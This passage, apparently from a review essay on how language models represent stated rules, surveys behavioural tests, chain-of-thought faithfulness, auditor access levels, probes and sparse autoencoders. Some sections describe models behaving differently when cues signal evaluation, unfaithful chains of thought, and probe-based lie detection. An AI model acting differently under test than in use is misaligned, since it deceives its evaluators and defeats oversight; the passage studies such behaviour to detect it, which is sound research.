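- The evaluator observes behaviour only on a finite set of conversations, H_E.
- The possible hypotheses include some in which the model's responses depend on the signal.
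- Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, predict the same responses on H_E and different responses elsewhere.

It follows that no behavioural test limited to H_E can tell θ from θ′. For any given signal, the probability of an observed conversation is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's questions and the model's responses. The hypothesis makes no difference to the questions, and the third assumption makes the responses equally probable. Averaging over the possible signals preserves the equality, so

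P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible dataset D.

The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption. It would still hold without the second, which mainly explains how two such hypotheses could arise in practice.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping into lava. One agent always tries to avoid the lava, while another takes risky shortcuts whenever there are few guardrails. In tests where guardrails were always present, the first agent failed in 0.009% of runs and the second in 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.4%.

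A second demonstration is more closely related to stated rules. Santos-Grueiro trained a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights to output one label when its opening instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced ordinary use. With the original announcements, the model chose correctly on every new user prompt. Across 2,880 cases with reworded announcements, it gave the right label in only 15.9% and no valid label in two-thirds. The perfect score had depended on the particular words in the announcements, much as a model might obey a rule that says "first" but not one that says "opening". Testing the model's behaviour with other wordings was enough to reveal this dependence.

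For rule representation, the theorem applies whenever two accounts predict different outputs on some untested prompt. The model needn't recognise that it is in a test. If all the test lists have three words and commas, that format can act as the signal. Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can change between testing and use:

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)),

where V measures the difference between the model's responses in the two settings, from 0 to 1, and I(Z; R) is the information that the signal Z carries about the setting R. If test prompts look exactly like the prompts in ordinary use, this information is zero and so is the difference. Researchers can therefore shrink the problem by drawing test prompts from the situations they care about.

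The theorem doesn't cover the table and the procedure, because Santos-Grueiro's hypotheses always differ in what the model would do somewhere. A simpler argument applies to them, and it needs neither a finite test nor a signal. Let m and m′ be two mechanisms that give every output the same probability on every input. Any dataset D of inputs and outputs is then equally probable under both, and Bayes' rule gives

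P(m | D) / P(m′ | D) = P(m) / P(m′).

The output data do not change the relative odds of the two mechanisms. Any reason to find one more credible must come from something else, such as the model's size, what training tends to produce, or the model's internal states.

The idea that training favours simple mechanisms is a fair argument against a giant table, but it is less help in choosing between a compact digest and a set of variables, because it is unclear which of these a transformer learns more easily. Santos-Grueiro replies to the argument from simplicity that ordinary training on about 1,500 examples was enough to make the Llama model's behaviour depend on the announcement. However, those examples required this behaviour, so they show that training can produce it, but not how often it would arise without them.

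Santos-Grueiro proposes recording internal states along with outputs. This can distinguish two hypotheses that predict the same outputs but different internal states. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that present methods are good enough for reliable guarantees. More than one explanation may also fit the internal evidence.

### Explanations that the model writes

A model can also describe what it is doing, whether in written steps before it answers (a chain of thought) or afterwards, if a user asks which rule it followed. These descriptions are also outputs. The model computes them just as it computes an answer, and they may be wrong about how it reached that answer.

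Unlike an explanation written after the answer, a chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model reads the steps it has written before it produces the rest. An experimenter who can edit those steps can test for this influence. If the model has written "the first word is lamp", the experimenter can replace "lamp" with "river" and see whether the final answer changes. A change would show that the answer depends on the written step, but not how the model found the first word when it wrote that step.

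Shah and colleagues summarise research on whether chains of thought reveal what caused a model's answers. Models sometimes justify a biased or already determined answer, or omit the factor that decided it. In some cases, a model's activations contained information about the answer before the model had written any reasoning. The form of the reasoning may also depend more on the requested format than on the model's computation.

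A model's explanation of how it followed a stated rule is especially weak evidence of the mechanism. The model can write "I chose lamp because you asked for the first word" using only the instruction and its answer. The program with the 2,000-row table could produce the same sentence by looking it up in an added column of explanations.

A model's explanations of its answers are also useful because they provide more outputs against which to test an account of the mechanism. If a model answered "l" instead of "lamp" and explained that it had looked for the first letter, it probably misread the instruction rather than searched the list incorrectly. More prompts could test that suggestion, but the explanation alone couldn't confirm it.

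### What well-chosen prompts can do

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, object to the view that experiments with prompts are inferior science. They distinguish prompt engineering, the search for whatever wording works best, from prompt science, in which researchers vary prompts to test falsifiable claims. Changing a prompt is an intervention, because the experimenter sets a cause and observes its effect. The experimenter can also test the same model again with one detail changed, which psychologists can't do as cleanly with people.

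A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues found that a model could decode such a cipher but had trouble encoding text with it. A general procedure that takes the size of the shift as a variable should work in both directions. This result, which came from the model's outputs alone, therefore counts against the idea that the model uses such a procedure.

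A model's mistakes can be particularly informative. When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at particular distances between the two numbers, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. Shah and colleagues likewise recommend looking at the conditions where rival theories make different predictions, because a model can score high overall and still fail on those conditions.

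Holtzman and Tan also argue that prompting has uncovered abilities nobody had thought to look for, while interpretability has mostly confirmed existing hypotheses. That is a good reason to start with behaviour, but discovering an ability does not identify the process behind it. Their claim that language models are not subject to observer effects is harder to accept, since Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models can recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

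Changing the prompt is also a limited test, because replacing "first" with "last" can alter everything the model computes afterwards. Rival accounts may make different predictions about what happens when the prompt still contains "first" but one internal state is set to the value it would have with "last". An experimenter who can change only the prompt cannot test that case.

Functionalists identify a state by the role it plays, not by what it is made of. They usually include its relations to other internal states in that role, and on that view the table and the procedure are different. Some functionalists would still say that two systems with the same behaviour on every input follow the rule equally well, which is reasonable for a user who only wants correct answers.

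The difference also matters in practice when someone changes the system, as with the 900 rows. Barez and colleagues point out that removing one ability from a model without damaging others may require finding the components responsible for it. They add that further training can change a mechanism without changing test scores. The functionalist's objection is stronger against finer distinctions, such as the one between the two ways of storing a waiting list, because these matter only if someone wants to predict or change something that depends on them.

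### Which claims behaviour can settle

A model's outputs on a suitable random sample from a defined set of prompts can establish how often it follows a rule across that set. Outputs can also show that a model has an ability, but, as Barez and colleagues note, they can't verify that an ability is absent. A different prompt might bring it out.

Behaviour can also refute any account that predicts the wrong output. A correct answer on a four-word list refutes a table limited to three-word lists, unless the answer was a lucky guess. If a model does equally well with "opening" and "first", that refutes a surface-cue account tied to the word "first". The general versions of the surface-cue and separate-skills accounts are harder to refute, because their defenders can add another cue or skill after each success. Researchers can prevent this only by stating each account's predictions before the test.

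Outputs can establish a weak claim about the model's internals. If changing only "first" to "last" reliably changes the answer from "lamp" to "coat", some information about the rule must be present in the activations and affect the output, since the model has no other route from the prompt to the answer. This doesn't show where the information is, whether it is still tied to the wording, or whether the represented position (first or last) can change while the rest of the rule stays the same. A model that stores the rule as a digest without separable parts could give the same answer to every prompt as a model that stores it as a set of variables. If so, researchers could tell them apart only by examining their internals.

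## What access to a model each kind of experiment requires

Whether researchers can examine a model's internals depends on who holds the model. A user of a commercial chatbot sees only the text it produces, while the company that trained it can read or change any activation and retrain the model. Several levels of access lie between these extremes, and each allows experiments that are impossible with sampled text alone.

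### From sampled text to retraining

Sampled text is enough for minimal pairs, such as two prompts with the same list, one with "first" and the other with "last". With token probabilities, an experimenter can also see how close the model came to a different answer. A model will usually answer "lamp" whether it gives that answer a probability of 0.95 or 0.55. To estimate a probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05 from text alone, an experimenter needs 100 samples, because √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. If "lamp" is a single token, the experimenter can read its probability from one run. This makes it possible to measure small effects, such as whether "opening" favours "lamp" less strongly than "first" does.

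Researchers need access to a model's activations to use probes, which can support the claim that the model encodes the rule. To test for a digest, they need the activations from the end of the instruction, before the model has processed the list.

Write access to activations lets a researcher change them during a run. Activation patching, steering and interchange interventions all depend on this, so it is the first level of access at which a researcher can test whether the model uses what it encodes. The researcher doesn't need the weights, because a remote interface could accept a vector, a layer and a token position, run the model on the developer's servers and return the answer.

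Gradients measure how fast an output would change if each number inside the model changed slightly. Let a be an activation in a first-word run, a′ the matching activation in a last-word run, and m the model's score for "coat" minus its score for "lamp". The effect of patching a′ into the first run is then roughly

m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇m(a).

A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has 1,024 heads. Patching them one at a time takes 1,024 runs, but a single backward pass gives gradients that estimate the effect of patching each one. This makes it practical to search a whole model for the pathway that carries a rule. The estimates can be wrong for large changes and can miss effects that require two components to change together, so researchers still have to patch the candidates the search finds.

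Someone who has the weights can do all of this without asking permission. They can also study a component without running a prompt. For example, they can calculate from an attention head's weights what the head would add to the residual stream for any vector it attends to. The result also applies to prompts that nobody has tried.

Researchers can use checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different stages of training, to find when a representation of a rule appeared. They can use the training data to check whether the model had seen the rule before. If they can also retrain the model, they can change the data and test the effect. For instance, they could remove every example in which "last" picks an item from a list, train the model again, and test whether it can still answer with the last word by combining what it learned about "first word" with other uses of "last". Success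 would favour the view that the model represents rules in a shared format over the view that it learns each rule as a separate skill.

| Access | Experiment it first makes possible | Claim about rules that it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | Minimal pairs, such as "first" and "last" with the same list | The rule affects the answer |
| Token probabilities | Measuring how far a new wording shifts the odds of "lamp" and "coat" | The rule affects the answer, even where the top answer stays the same |
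| Reading activations | Probes | The model encodes the rule |
| Writing activations | Activation patching, steering, interchange interventions | The model uses the rule, and the rule has the parts an account describes |
| Gradients | Searching all components for the ones that matter | A given pathway carries the rule |
| Weights | Working out what a component does without running prompts | The pathway works the same way on untested prompts |
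| Checkpoints and training data | Comparing a model before and after instruction tuning; searching the data for the rule | The representation arose at a given stage, or the rule was new to the model |
| Ability to retrain | Leaving out chosen examples and testing again | Rules share a format, or depend on separately learned skills |

The order is approximate. A company can let customers train a model further through a remote interface without showing them a single activation.

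### What makes an experiment controlled

An experiment on the running example should change "first" to "last" and nothing else. That is difficult with a commercial service, because the provider may update the model between runs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders need continued access to the same version to replicate a result.

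The provider may also put a hidden system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text. This prompt may contain its own rules, such as to answer in full sentences, and every later activation can depend on it. Researchers who want to patch the last token of the instruction also need to know the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each turn begins and ends, because it may add tokens after the instruction.

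Deterministic settings make the model give the same output for the same input. Without them, a change from "lamp" to "coat" after a patch could be due to chance.

A log of every intervention shows readers how many the researcher tried, which they need to know to judge whether the best result arose by chance. A researcher who patches 32 layers at 20 token positions has tried 640 places. If patching had no real effect anywhere, but each place had a 5% chance of passing a statistical test, about 32 of the 640 would still pass.

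Researchers can see what instruction tuning changed by comparing checkpoints of the same model from before and after tuning. The study of invented languages lacked such checkpoints, but anyone can download the base version of OLMo-2 and the versions from later training stages. Bigoulaeva and colleagues compared the base version with one trained by supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses, and with one trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. Their evidence suggests that the base model already forms a summary of the instruction, but only the tuned versions use it to select how later layers process the question. Studying the tuned versions alone could not have separated forming the summary from using it.

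Such a comparison requires an accurate training history for each checkpoint. Bigoulaeva and colleagues say the DPO model did not go through supervised fine-tuning. DPO usually starts from a model that has, and if that was the case here, the difference between the base and DPO versions would combine the effects of both stages.

Open training data allows further experiments. Ai2, the institute that develops the OLMo models, reported in September 2026 that the interpretability company Goodfire had used OLMo's published training materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test fixes. The same approach might show which examples led a model to follow the rule "answer with the last word".

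### Levels of access and their security costs

Most of the 2026 work on outside access concerns tests for dangerous behaviour, but the levels of access it defines also affect who could study how models represent rules. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. Black-box access covers prompts and outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds limited information about the internals, such as token probabilities and some activations, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access adds gradients and the ability to view and change all the activations.

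Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, by combining these depths with information about the model and time to study it. The levels correspond to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. The researchers think companies could provide AL2 now. They mention activations in their definition of grey-box access but not in their list for AL2. A researcher with AL2 could therefore measure token probabilities but not train a probe, so most of the experiments in the table need AL3. As of January 2026, according to the paper, no outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model.

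*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of audit by how much confidence each can provide. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, although the paper describes the top two levels as infeasible for now. A researcher who does an interpretability study through a remote interface also has to trust that the vectors it returns come from the model in question.

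Companies have reasons to restrict access. According to Charnock and colleagues, token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and activations and gradients could help an outsider reconstruct parts of the model, possibly its weights. An evaluator who works for several companies might also carry knowledge from one to another.

A remote interface can reduce the first of these risks because the weights stay on the developer's servers. It would support every experiment in the table up to gradients if researchers could choose the layer and position. To reveal less, it could train a probe on the server and return only the probe's accuracy. Charnock and colleagues also discuss secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, and cryptographic proofs, but note that these must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

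The other main proposal is on-site work. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Lawyers who handle mergers call such a group a clean team. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, from October 2026, describes further measures under discussion, such as having company staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two rival companies at once.

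These measures would all allow a good study of how a model represents rules, but limits on publication might prevent one. Other researchers could not check a patching result if the company had removed the layer, position or effect size from the report.

### How much deeper access helps

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what an auditor gains from deeper access. They simulated three kinds of audit but did not prove a general result. In each simulation, a small neural network had to detect or estimate something about a target model. They varied how much of the target this network could see, how many queries it could use and how large it was.

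In the first audit, the auditing network estimated how differently a small classifier treated two groups. Deeper access to the classifier reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger auditing network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the difference in treatment is defined by the classifier's outputs.

The second audit tested whether a developer had secretly reported the classifier's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen dishonest case above a randomly chosen honest one (0.5 is chance). With only the classifier's final decision, the network stayed at about 0.5 however much data it had. The classifier's raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06 and the one nearest the input 0.05, but the middle layer added almost nothing. Activations from several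 layers are also harder to fake convincingly than an answer, so an auditor has more reason to trust them.

The third audit used four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights and tested whether a reply was a lie. Access to one hidden layer near the output raised the score by 0.13, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less on average. With 3,000 transcripts, the network scored 0.90 without hidden layers and 0.98 with one. With one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts, it scored 0.92.

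A test for a digest needs activations from the end of the instruction, at whichever layers the digest forms. Goyal and colleagues averaged activations over the model's reply, so their results don't establish that one layer is enough to study rules. None of their levels of access included changing activations, so the experiments don't measure what a researcher would gain by doing so. Their scores are only lower bounds on what each level allows, because a better auditing method might achieve more with the same access.

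The lie-detection results also show how reading activations can mislead. With full access and the most data, the network's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies it had not been trained on. In the training examples, the model lied because a system prompt told it to, and Goyal and colleagues suggest that the network may have partly detected that instruction in the activations instead of the lie.

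### Which models outsiders can open in late 2026

Anyone can download the weights of many capable models, including the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models in the lie-detection audit. With the weights, researchers can read and change a model's activations, compute gradients and train the model further. OLMo is more useful for questions about training, because its training data and intermediate versions are also public.

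Outsiders can generally only query OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. Even official evaluators have mostly received only expanded query access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June through a remote interface, with access to the model's raw chain of thought and a version called "railfree". METR's list of what OpenAI provided doesn't include activations. Developers have much greater access to their own models. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how Anthropic translated activations of Claude Opus 4.6 into English during pre-release checks, but outsiders can't repeat that work on the same model.

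Both companies have since promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, committed in September to "employee-like access", and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire will analyse "model internals" to monitor and debug training, which almost certainly requires reading activations. It is less clear whether Goodfire may also change activations, or on which models. Goodfire describes its access as "deep", but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that nobody has defined the word.

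The quoted terms for the other three organisations don't mention activations. METR will sample from checkpoints of one large training run, and Apollo Research will send queries to intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A researcher who has a checkpoint's weights can run nearly every experiment in the table, but one who can only query the checkpoint gets only its outputs.

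Anthropic has promised access comparable to an employee's, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Taken literally, that would include activations, since some of its employees work with them. But Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see when it named the Accenture-owned business its first embedded evaluator, according to Reuters. These programmes also focus on safety, not on how models represent stated rules. Goodfire's findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

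### From open models to closed ones

For now, outside researchers have to use open models to study how language models represent rules. A mechanism found in an open model shows that a transformer trained on text can follow a stated rule that way, but it doesn't establish whether a particular closed model does the same.

A finding about where one open model keeps information may not hold for a closed model, or even for another open one. Open and closed language models are generally transformers that go through the same two stages of training, which is a reason to expect similar mechanisms, but similar training doesn't guarantee the same internal organisation. Among Goyal and colleagues' four open models, AUROC from the reply text alone ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, and only Mistral kept gaining from deeper layers.

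Model size adds to the uncertainty. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire had tested a new probe-based training method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Thomas Fel, one of the method's developers, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly. That is possible, but a larger model also has room for more ways to compute the same answer, which could make any one of them harder to isolate.

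Finding the same mechanism in many open models, across different sizes and developers, would make it more likely that closed models use it too. But it would not support the kind of statistical conclusion that a random sample of prompts allows, because companies don't choose at random which models to keep closed. They often withhold their most capable models, along with the details of how they trained them.

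Researchers can also test a mechanism's predictions on a closed model. Suppose that in several open models, the state for "last" fades when a long passage separates the instruction from the list, so the models start to answer with the first word. If a closed model made the same unusual mistake at similar distances, that would be some evidence for a similar mechanism, although a different one could cause the same mistake. To test the mechanism directly, the developer could fix the predictions in advance, run the published patching experiment on its own model, and report every result.

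## Probes: what can be decoded from activations

Probes test whether a model encodes a rule. They are among the cheapest internal experiments, because they need only read access to activations.

### Fitting a probe

A researcher should first check that the model can follow the rules. Bigoulaeva and colleagues score whether the answer is correct and, separately, whether it is a kind of answer the instruction allows. If the instruction asks for the first word of "lamp, river, coat", the answer "river" is incorrect but is still an allowed kind of answer.

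The researcher then writes several hundred prompts, half with "answer with the first word of the list" and half with "answer with the last word of the list". The model processes each prompt, and the researcher saves the activation h from one layer and one token position, labelling it 1 for "first" and 0 for "last". A linear probe turns each activation into a score and the score into a probability:

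s = w · h + b

P("first" | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far each activation lies along it. The researcher then fixes w and b and tests the probe on prompts it wasn't trained on.

The activation at the full stop that ends the instruction is the same whatever list follows. If each rule had only one wording, several hundred prompts would therefore yield only two different activations, one for each rule, and any probe that separated them would score 100% on new lists. To avoid this, the researcher has to vary the wording or take activations from a position after the list.

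### The word or the rule

Even a probe that passes a proper test on new lists may have learned only to detect information about the token "first", which an attention head can copy to later positions.

*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish activations for the same questions with and without a 15-token instruction to think step by step. The paper notes that any difference must come from the instruction, but the presence of those 15 tokens could produce it regardless of their meaning. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for malicious requests on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of these questions.

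Testing a probe on paraphrases can partly rule out the possibility that it detects only the words used to state a rule. For example, a researcher can train the probe on rules that use "first" and "last" and test it on rules that use "opening" and "closing". But words with similar meanings often have similar input vectors, so a better test would describe the position without any such word, as in "answer with the word that no other word comes before".

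Use-versus-mention prompts all contain both "first" and "last", but only one of the two words states the rule. "The password is 'last'. Answer with the first word of the list" has the same words as "The password is 'first'. Answer with the last word of the list", so a probe can't tell them apart by counting words. The researcher also has to vary the order of the two sentences, or the probe could learn which word comes later instead.

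To test a probe on held-out rules, the researcher trains it on one pair of rules and tests it on another pair, such as "give the earliest year" and "give the latest year". Success would suggest that the probe's direction represents something like an end of a series, which both pairs share, but failure is harder to interpret.

### What the controls measure

A probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labels on a few hundred training prompts, so its training score means little. To measure how high a test score can get by luck, a researcher can repeat the whole procedure many times with shuffled labels, including picking the best of many layers.

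Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control for what the probe itself can learn. In a control task, each word gets an arbitrary label that it keeps wherever it appears. For example, *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) describes a probe for 17 parts of speech and a control in which every word has one of 17 random labels. The probe can do well on the control only by memorizing which word has which label. The difference between the two scores is its selectivity:

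selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

According to Barez and colleagues, high selectivity indicates that the representation really encodes the property. But it doesn't establish which property the representation encodes. A probe that detects a trace of the word "first" can be highly selective, because the activations do contain that trace.

The measure is also disputed. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so the control score depended on the activations as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to penalizing probes for memorizing and recommends more complex probes, which are less likely to miss information. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a small neural network predicted one model's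 success better than a linear probe in one setting, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.64. For stated rules, however, a powerful probe might itself derive "the first word" from traces of the wording "no other word comes before", even if the model had never done so.

Other controls target a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that separate successful from failed states in a model's written reasoning. Success was more common at some points in the reasoning than at others, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of the controls by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

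For rules, the most useful control is often a surface baseline, a classifier trained only on features such as the prompt's word counts. This classifier would score 100% on plain first-word and last-word prompts, so no probe could do better. It would score 50% on the password prompts, so a probe that scores higher must be using information that word counts don't contain.

### A direction that predicts compliance

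The best-known probes for instructions predict whether the model will follow them. In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, first released in 2024, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) tested whether four chat models complied with five types of rule that a program can check. The rules required or banned certain keywords, set how often a keyword should appear, asked for placeholders, or fixed the closing sentence. The researchers combined each type with the same 100 writing tasks, such as writing a résumé.

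Linear probes on the activation at the end of the prompt predicted whether the model would follow a rule on new writing tasks, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88. When the researchers left one type of rule out of training and tested on it, the average AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.56. Training on 25 types instead of five didn't help much.

Heo and colleagues conclude that the models have an "instruction-following dimension" that works across tasks but not across types of rule. A simpler explanation may be that each probe learned to recognise the type of rule and predict that type's usual success rate. This could have happened if they trained each probe on all the types together, as their description suggests. If a model complied with one type 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, a probe that detected only the type would reach an AUROC of 0.81 with equal numbers of each, but would be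 useless on a third type. Success rates did differ between types, since one model always complied with the keyword-frequency rule. Shuffling the labels within each type, as in the control for position, would show how much of the score comes from recognising the type.

The researchers also added the probe's direction to the models' activations. Compliance rose from 57 to 59% in the model that gained least and from 58 to 64% in the one that gained most, while random directions lowered it slightly. The direction therefore has a modest effect on behaviour. In a test on 20 prompts with banned keywords, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning moved the activations along this direction more than simplifying the rule or making the task more familiar did. This fits the surface-cue account better than the idea that the direction represents the rule's content.

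Later work has made a single direction for compliance look less likely. *Weight Patching* (2026) extracts a separate vector for each of six instructions. The researchers checked which output words each vector favoured and concluded that the vectors act as abstract controls, not as traces of the prompt's wording. That check is weak, because such traces could lie in directions that the output layer doesn't read. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), researchers strengthened a mechanism that makes models express the values a prompt asks for. On simple checkable rules, this cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 30% to 15% and also lowered that of a small Qwen model, while a larger Qwen model improved by at most two percentage points. Strong steering can damage a model in general, so the result mainly shows that strengthening compliance with one kind of instruction didn't reliably improve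 compliance with another.

### Nine tasks in three models

Rocchetti and Ferrara made the most direct test of whether there is a universal signal. They used nine tasks, from counting characters to writing a positive review, and three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They trained "specialist" probes on one task each, and a general probe on all nine, to classify whether a response satisfied the instruction before it. The table gives accuracy averaged over all probes, layers and positions.

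| Task | Example | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | A sentence with 30 characters | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Word exclusion | A sentence without "dog" | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| JSON format | An animal described in JSON, a data format | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Word count | A sentence with 4 words | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Register | A formal text | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
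| Word inclusion | A sentence with "dog" | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Toxicity | A non-toxic comment | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment | A positive review | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Topic | A news text about sports | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| General probe | All nine | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The specialist probes average 0.75, 0.76 and 0.71 in the three models, 4 to 8 percentage points above the general probe. Accuracy rose above 0.9 within the first layers on the four tasks at the top of the table, but peaked in later layers on tasks involving meaning or style.

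Specialist probes also transferred poorly to most other tasks, with exceptions such as Llama's topic probe, which scored 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and word exclusion. Rocchetti and Ferrara see these exceptions as a sign that related tasks share some skills.

For the ablations, they trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and continued until accuracy fell below 0.55. They then tested a different task's probe on the reduced activations and calculated

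normalised drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5).

A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 gives 0.5, because the probe has lost half of what it had achieved above chance. Large drops were rare and often went in only one direction. In Llama, for instance, the topic probe depended on information from sentiment and word exclusion. Removing the general probe's information hardly affected most specialist probes.

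Rocchetti and Ferrara's ablations changed only the probes' inputs. They call these ablations causal, but the model never ran with the reduced activations, so the experiment shows which encoded information overlaps but not which information the model uses.

They also report that accuracy stayed near 0.5 until the response began, and conclude that models monitor compliance as they write instead of planning it. The study's design makes this accuracy almost unavoidable. The responses came from a fixed collection, with some written by other models and some by people. To create failures, the researchers paired a prompt with a response that was correct for a different one, such as a 20-word sentence after a request for five words. Before the response begins, an activation depends only on the prompt, so if a prompt appears equally often with good and bad responses, no probe could do better than chance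 at that point. The result therefore isn't evidence about whether a model plans its own responses, even though it seems to contradict Heo and colleagues.

### What weak transfer shows

The conclusion that there is no universal mechanism also relies on the assumption that a shared signal would make probes transfer well. A made-up example shows why it might not. Suppose a successful response shifts the activation by one unit along a direction common to all nine tasks, and by two units along a direction specific to its own task. A failure shifts it equally far the other way, and every direction has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracies are

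specialist on its own task: Φ(√(1² + 2²)) ≈ 99%

specialist on another task: Φ(1/√5) ≈ 67%

best general linear probe: Φ(√(1 + 4/9)) ≈ 89%

specialist without the common direction: Φ(2) ≈ 98%

The specialist transfers badly because it gives most weight to its own task's direction, which adds only noise on other tasks. The general probe performs worse than the specialists, and removing the common direction barely lowers the specialists' performance. The example reproduces all three of Rocchetti and Ferrara's main findings, even though it has a common direction that alone would classify every task with 84% accuracy.

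The example works only because the task-specific signals are stronger than the shared one. The findings are therefore good evidence against a dominant linear signal of compliance in these three models, but not against a weaker one. A nonlinear signal is also possible. Rocchetti and Ferrara trained some nonlinear probes, but used the best linear probes to test transfer and ablation.

Whether a probe transfers between tasks can depend on the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained to separate true from false arithmetic statements transferred only weakly to factual statements, but it reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on them when the prompt asked the model to judge whether they were true. Weak transfer under one set of prompts therefore doesn't show that the tasks have nothing in common. Even with prompts that asked for a judgment, however, the paper's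 probes failed on harder tasks.

The larger problem is that the probes tested for compliance, and a model could represent "first word" and "last letter" in one shared format without computing whether a finished answer complies. Some of the labels also had little to do with the instruction. Every JSON prompt asked for JSON, so the probe could succeed by detecting malformed text. The separate-skills account predicts weak transfer, but so does a variable-binding account in which models have no general compliance signal.

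### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for directions without labels. It is a separate network that turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = f(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The function f prevents negative values. The first term of the loss penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalizes large or numerous nonzero entries in z. Each entry in z corresponds to a "feature", a direction that the autoencoder can add when it rebuilds h. In *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives* (2025), h has 4,096 numbers and z has 65,536.

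Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, or by changing it and observing the model's output. The scoring guide in *ScopeSAE* (2026) separates features tied to one word and its forms from features that respond to a concept expressed in different words. A feature that activated on "first" but not on "opening" would be tied to the word. One that activated on both, and also on "the word that no other word comes before", would be a better candidate for part of how the model represents the rule.

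Current results on instructions mostly concern the behaviour that instructions produce. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* and found features that made the models more likely to refuse requests. Such a feature could trigger a learned habit, so this result doesn't show how a model would represent a new rule about what to refuse.

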